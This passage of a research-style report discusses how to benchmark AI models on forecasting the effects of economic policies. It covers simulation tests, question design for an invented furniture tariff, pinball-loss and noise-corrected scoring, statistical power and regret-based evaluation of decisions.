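Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the Institute tested models on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. A new test is under way. Alexander also describes estimating a policy's effect by asking for forecasts under many combinations of background conditions, then comparing those that differ only in the policy. In the invented economy, this would mean comparing strong years with strong years, but in a real one somebody has to think of every condition that matters. There are no studies of how well the method works.

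### Replaying the world with one change

In a simulation, researchers can observe what happens both with and without a change. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete. They copied a saved game, made one change, such as adding 500 gold to a treasury, and played the new version forward.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) is a larger version that includes an epidemic simulator. Models read about an outbreak among 5,000 simulated people and forecast new infections, with and without a vaccination campaign. The researchers ran each situation 1,000 times with different random events to compare the forecasts with the range of outcomes.

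All 23 models included in the vaccination results did better than a simple forecast that ignored the vaccine. But without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations. In Freeciv, when the researchers revealed a fact that made a real difference to an outcome, models usually revised their forecasts in the right direction, but they got the size wrong so often that their forecasts didn't improve on average. The researchers asked for the lowest available reasoning settings, so the models could probably have done better.

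Lee and colleagues separately score predictions of infections with and without the vaccine. They could also score the predicted difference between the two, which is the vaccine's effect. A similar test with a DSGE or CGE simulator would show whether a model can predict the effects of policies in the simulated economy, though the simulator's equations may not describe the real economy accurately.

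### The empty cells

The table shows what existing tests cover. A dash means that the test lacks the feature.

| What it measures | Test | Forecast recorded before the outcome | Scores the size of a policy effect | Scores a range of outcomes | Expert or official rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published statistics | LiveMacroEval | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Treatment effects | Vivalt | – | Yes, mostly in experiments | Yes | – |
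| Household behaviour | HouseholdBench | – | A few hypothetical choices | – | – |
| Economic reasoning | STEER-ME | – | – | – | – |
| Economy-wide effects | None | – | – | – | – |

No test has all four features, and the row that matters most for a tariff is empty.

### What a policy benchmark needs

Researchers should collect forecasts after a government publishes a proposal but before it decides whether to adopt it. Once the government has adopted a tariff, share prices and company announcements start to reveal its effects, and a model that searches the web can report them instead of forecasting them. Researchers should also record the exact question, the model's version and whatever the model read, because developers update models and withdraw old ones.

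Each question also has to state which alternative the policy is being compared with. Suppose a tax cut will expire in December. Extending it costs the government $100 billion a year compared with letting it expire, but nothing compared with keeping this year's tax rates. Two forecasters could disagree by $100 billion because they chose different alternatives. The question should also either make clear that other countries may retaliate and interest rates may change in response to the policy, or specify what the retaliation and interest rates will be.

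A single-number forecast leaves out risks a minister would want to know about. For example, a tariff's most likely effect might be to reduce output by 0.1%, but it might also have a one-in-ten chance of starting a trade war that reduces output by 2%. Forecasters should therefore give a range of outcomes with probabilities, but ForecastBench's yes-or-no questions don't collect these. The Institute planned to add questions about ranges in autumn 2026.

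A benchmark should ask for forecasts at several dates, because a policy's effects change over time. After the 2025 tariffs, the prices of American-made goods took nine to twelve months to rise fully, so a test that ended after three months would have rewarded forecasts that missed the later rise. Early results are still useful, because the model may be obsolete before the later ones arrive.

The epidemic simulation shows why the choice of comparison forecasts matters. Every model beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, but most lost to the equations in the test without a vaccine. For economic policy, the comparisons should include the official budget forecast, a CGE estimate for trade measures, a panel of economists and the no-change baseline. All the forecasts should be made on the same day for the same question. It would also be worth testing economists who use the model, since a ministry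 would probably use it that way.

Finally, the test needs many independent policies. The United States has changed its tariffs more than 50 times since Trump returned to office, but those changes affected many of the same firms, which were using up the same stockpiles and trying to guess what the government would do next. A model that misjudged those firms would be wrong about most of the changes.

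### Scoring an outcome nobody observed

Researchers can sometimes estimate what would have happened without a policy from people or places that didn't get it.

The cleanest way is to randomise the roll-out. If a government can't start a job-search programme everywhere at once, a lottery can decide which districts go first, and the others show what would have happened without it. The estimate will still contain chance error. If changes in unemployment typically differ between districts by one percentage point (one SD) and each group has 50 districts, the standard error of the comparison is:

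√(1²/50 + 1²/50) = 0.2 points

The 95% margin of error is about 0.4 points, so an estimated fall of 0.3 points could easily be due to chance. As in the earlier job-search example, people in the first districts may also take jobs from people in the others. Once every district has the programme, no districts are left for comparison.

Eligibility thresholds offer another comparison. Suppose firms with fewer than 50 workers qualify for a wage subsidy. Firms with 49 workers are probably much like firms with 50, so a sudden difference in hiring at the threshold is good evidence of the subsidy's effect. But the estimate may be wrong for a shop with three workers. Some firms may also stay at 49 workers to keep the subsidy, in which case the firms on either side of the threshold would no longer be alike.

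When states or countries adopt a policy at different times, researchers can compare early adopters with those that haven't adopted it yet. This assumes the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths, which is doubtful if the early adopters acted because their economies were in trouble. Using places that already have the policy as the comparison group causes another error. Suppose a training scheme raises wages by 1% in its first year and another 1% in its second. State A starts the scheme a year before state B. In the year B starts, the scheme raises wages by 1% in both states, so comparing them suggests it has no effect.

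National tariffs usually allow none of these comparisons across the whole economy, so researchers have to wait for good estimates from studies that combine data with economic assumptions. Different assumptions can produce different estimates, as they did when Federal Reserve economists estimated the tariffs' effect on inflation. If the organisers choose which study to use after seeing the forecasts, they can decide which forecaster wins. They should name the research teams in advance, have each team publish its method before the data arrive, and report every forecaster's accuracy against each team's estimate and against the average estimate.

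### One tariff question

Here is how a question about an invented tariff might look:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Policy | An extra 10% tariff on all imported furniture from 1 July 2027 |
| Alternative | Furniture tariffs stay as they were on 1 March 2027 |
| Outcome | Percentage difference the policy makes to consumer prices of furniture |
| Dates | October 2027, July 2028 and July 2030 |
| Deadline | 1 March 2027, before the government decides |
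| Forecast | 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for each date |
| Answer | Average estimate from three named teams using methods published before the tariff starts |
| Cancelled if | The tariff has not started by 1 October 2027 |

The question stays open if the government later cuts the tariff. Governments have more reason to withdraw the tariffs that do the most damage, so cancelling the question in such cases would tend to remove those tariffs from the benchmark.

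The teams could compare furniture prices with those of other household goods whose tariffs didn't change. This would give a reasonable estimate for furniture, but it would miss anything that affects all prices, such as a stronger currency. To answer a question about overall inflation, the teams would need estimates from models of the whole economy, which would be much less certain.

Evaluators can then score each percentile forecast with pinball loss, as Lee and colleagues do in their simulations. A lower loss is better. For the 90th percentile, the loss is 0.9 times the error if the outcome is higher than forecast and 0.1 times the error if it is lower. The weights are reversed for the 10th percentile, and both are 0.5 for the 50th.

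Suppose the teams estimate that furniture prices were 4% higher in July 2028 because of the tariff:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | 50th percentile | 90th percentile | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGE estimate | 3% | 5% | 8% | 0.33 |
| Model A | 2% | 6% | 10% | 0.60 |
| Model B | 5.5% | 6% | 6.5% | 0.87 |
| No change | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.00 |

Models A and B have the same middle forecast, but B does worse because its forecast was too confident. Both easily beat the no-change baseline, but the CGE estimate beats both. A ministry that already has a CGE model would therefore gain nothing on this question by replacing it with either model.

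### Too few policies

A single forecast is weak evidence of a model's skill, and there are few national policies to test it on. Suppose a model's forecasts are more accurate than the budget office's for 65% of policies. In a test with 20 policies, the model would need to be more accurate on at least 15 for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which would happen only about a quarter of the time. Researchers would need about 85 independent policies to detect the model's advantage 80% of the time, but den Besten and colleagues found only 21 usable US tariff changes since 1840.

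Smaller policies could provide more test cases. States, provinces and cities change minimum wages, sales taxes and benefits much more often than countries overhaul their tariffs, and neighbours that didn't make the same change provide a comparison. Forecasting the effects of these changes accurately would make it more believable that a model understands how people and firms respond. It would be weaker evidence that the model can forecast the effects of policies that also move exchange rates and interest rates.

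### Errors in the answer key

Estimates of a policy's effect contain noise, as the results of experiments do, and researchers can correct for it in the same way as Vivalt. If the noise is unrelated to the forecasts and SE is the standard error of each estimate, then on average:

Measured MSE = true MSE + average SE²

Subtracting the average squared standard error from the measured MSE therefore gives an estimate of how far the forecasts were from the true effects. Here are four invented policies, with effects on employment in percentage points:

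| Policy | Forecast | Estimate | SE | Squared error | SE² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Average | | | | 0.20 | 0.135 |

The adjusted MSE is 0.20 − 0.135 = 0.065, so about two-thirds of the measured error comes from the estimates. The forecaster's typical error falls from 0.45 points to about 0.25.

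The correction subtracts the same amount from the MSE of any two forecasters scored on the same policies, so it doesn't change which one is ahead, but it does change the percentage lead. If the forecaster's measured MSE is 0.20 and a rival's is 0.30, the forecaster's is a third lower. After the correction, the values are 0.065 and 0.165, and the forecaster's is 61% lower.

It works only as an average over many policies. For policy B alone, it would give a squared error of −0.05, which is impossible. Suppose the estimates for ten national tariffs each have a standard error of 0.5 points, while a model's forecasts typically miss the true effects by 0.3 points. The measured MSE would average 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, nearly three-quarters of it noise. The average squared noise would also vary by about 0.11 from one set of ten tariffs to another. That is more than the 0.09 researchers are trying to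 measure, so they couldn't reliably tell this model from a much better one.

The correction also removes only the noise that standard errors measure. If every study of a job programme leaves out the jobs that participants take from other people, all the estimates will be too high, and a model that makes the same mistake will score better than one that accounts for those jobs.

### Scoring the decision

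A forecast matters to a government mainly because it can change a decision, and the most accurate forecast doesn't always lead to the best one. Economists measure the cost of a bad choice by its regret:

Regret = value of the best option − value of the chosen option

Suppose a government considers two programmes that cost $100 million each, and approves one if the forecast benefit exceeds the cost:

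| | True benefit | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | $110m | $95m | $180m |
| Programme 2 | $60m | $75m | $130m |

For programme 1, A's forecast misses by $15 million and B's by $70 million. But A's advice is to reject a programme that would have produced a net gain of $10 million, while B correctly recommends it. If the test stopped there, B would look like the better adviser. On programme 2, however, B's advice wastes $40 million and A's wastes nothing, so A's total regret is $10 million and B's is $40 million. Regret scores can therefore be misleading when there are only a few decisions, and researchers should report them alongside forecast accuracy.

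Measuring regret would also reveal the error that MSE and calibration did not detect in the example of the strong and weak economy. The forecaster with the lower MSE predicts higher growth in years with tariffs than in years without them, so a minister who relied on that difference would adopt every tariff and lose half a percentage point of growth each time.

To calculate regret, somebody has to decide how much a job is worth compared with lower prices, or a dollar for a poor household compared with a dollar for a rich one. A government should set these weights before it sees the forecasts. Otherwise it could choose weights that favour the policy it already wanted. Researchers also need to know what rejected policies would have done. For small, repeated decisions, such as which towns get a training grant, a government could decide some of the close cases by lottery and compare the results.

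A more direct test would give the model's forecasts to 100 randomly chosen local councils, give another 100 only their usual advice, and compare the jobs, incomes and costs that followed. It would also show whether officials ignore good forecasts or trust bad ones, which can't be measured by scoring the forecasts alone.
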